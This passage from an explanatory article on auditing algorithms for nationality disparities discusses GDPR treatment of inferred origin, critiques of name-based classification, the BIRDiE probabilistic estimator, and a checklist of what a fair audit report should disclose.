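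Citizenship is not itself one of the GDPR's special categories of data, so a survey that asks only about citizenship may not need to rely on Article 4a, though one that asks about ancestry probably would. Inferring origin from names may still fall under the special-category rules, since a list of applicants with their probable ethnic backgrounds is arguably sensitive data even when many entries are wrong.

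### The objection that inference misrecognises people

Some critics object to name-based inference even when it gives the right average. The sociologists Jeffrey Lockhart, Molly King and Christin Munsch argued in 2023 that it misrecognises people, and that it does so more often for some groups than others. A classifier that labels a Kenyan citizen Indian because of his surname repeats a mistake that people may have made about him all his life. Name-based inference is most likely to mislabel people whose families migrated or married across borders.

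One reply is that an audit can estimate differences between groups without labeling individuals. The weighted estimator and BIRDiE both use probabilities, so neither has to classify anyone as Indian or Kenyan. In the North Carolina test, BIRDiE gave similar results whether its probabilities used each voter's county or census block, although using blocks classified individuals more accurately. Its developers argue that this reduces the incentive to collect more personal data. They also cite a survey experiment in which people found studies of racial disparities more acceptable when the estimates were accurate than when they were too high or too low.

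The reply only partly succeeds. BIRDiE's updated probabilities are better guesses about individuals than its initial ones. In North Carolina, they raised the share of voters whose most likely race was correct from 79.6% to 82.9%. The developers urge caution about releasing these probabilities. Using probabilities can also misrecognise people collectively. If a classifier gives Kenyans with Punjabi names almost no chance of being Kenyan, their experience barely affects the Kenyan average and counts towards the Indian one instead. A validation sample therefore has an ethical justification as well as a statistical one, because a survey lets some of these people report their own nationality and the correction then applies their answers to people with similar labels.

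### What an audit report should disclose

A report should contain enough for a reader to redo the correction under different assumptions:

- **The trait.** The report should state whether it concerns citizenship, birthplace or ancestry, and what the classifier's training labels record.
- **The classifier.** This includes its version, the mix of countries used as its prior, the prompt if it is a language model, and whether it is related to the audited model.
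- **The people left out.** The auditor should give the number of names that the classifier didn't label or that fell below a cut-off, with their average outcome.
- **The confusion matrix.** Readers need counts for each pair of countries, the population they come from, and the response rate by label and outcome.
- **Both gaps.** The uncorrected and corrected gaps should appear side by side, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the confusion matrix.
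- **The assumption.** The auditor should explain why errors are random, or why names do or don't affect the outcome directly, and give the bounds without that assumption. For a model that sees names, the result of rerunning it without them belongs here too.
- **The tipping point.** This is how far the assumption would have to fail before the gap disappeared.
- **The comparisons.** The report should list every pair of countries tested, including those without a significant gap, and say when the auditor chose any regional groups.

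The main result for the Russian and Belarusian applicants would read, "The measured gap is 4.7 points. If classification errors are random within each nationality, the true gap is about 10 points (95% interval 7.3 to 12.7), based on 400 applicants who reported their nationality."
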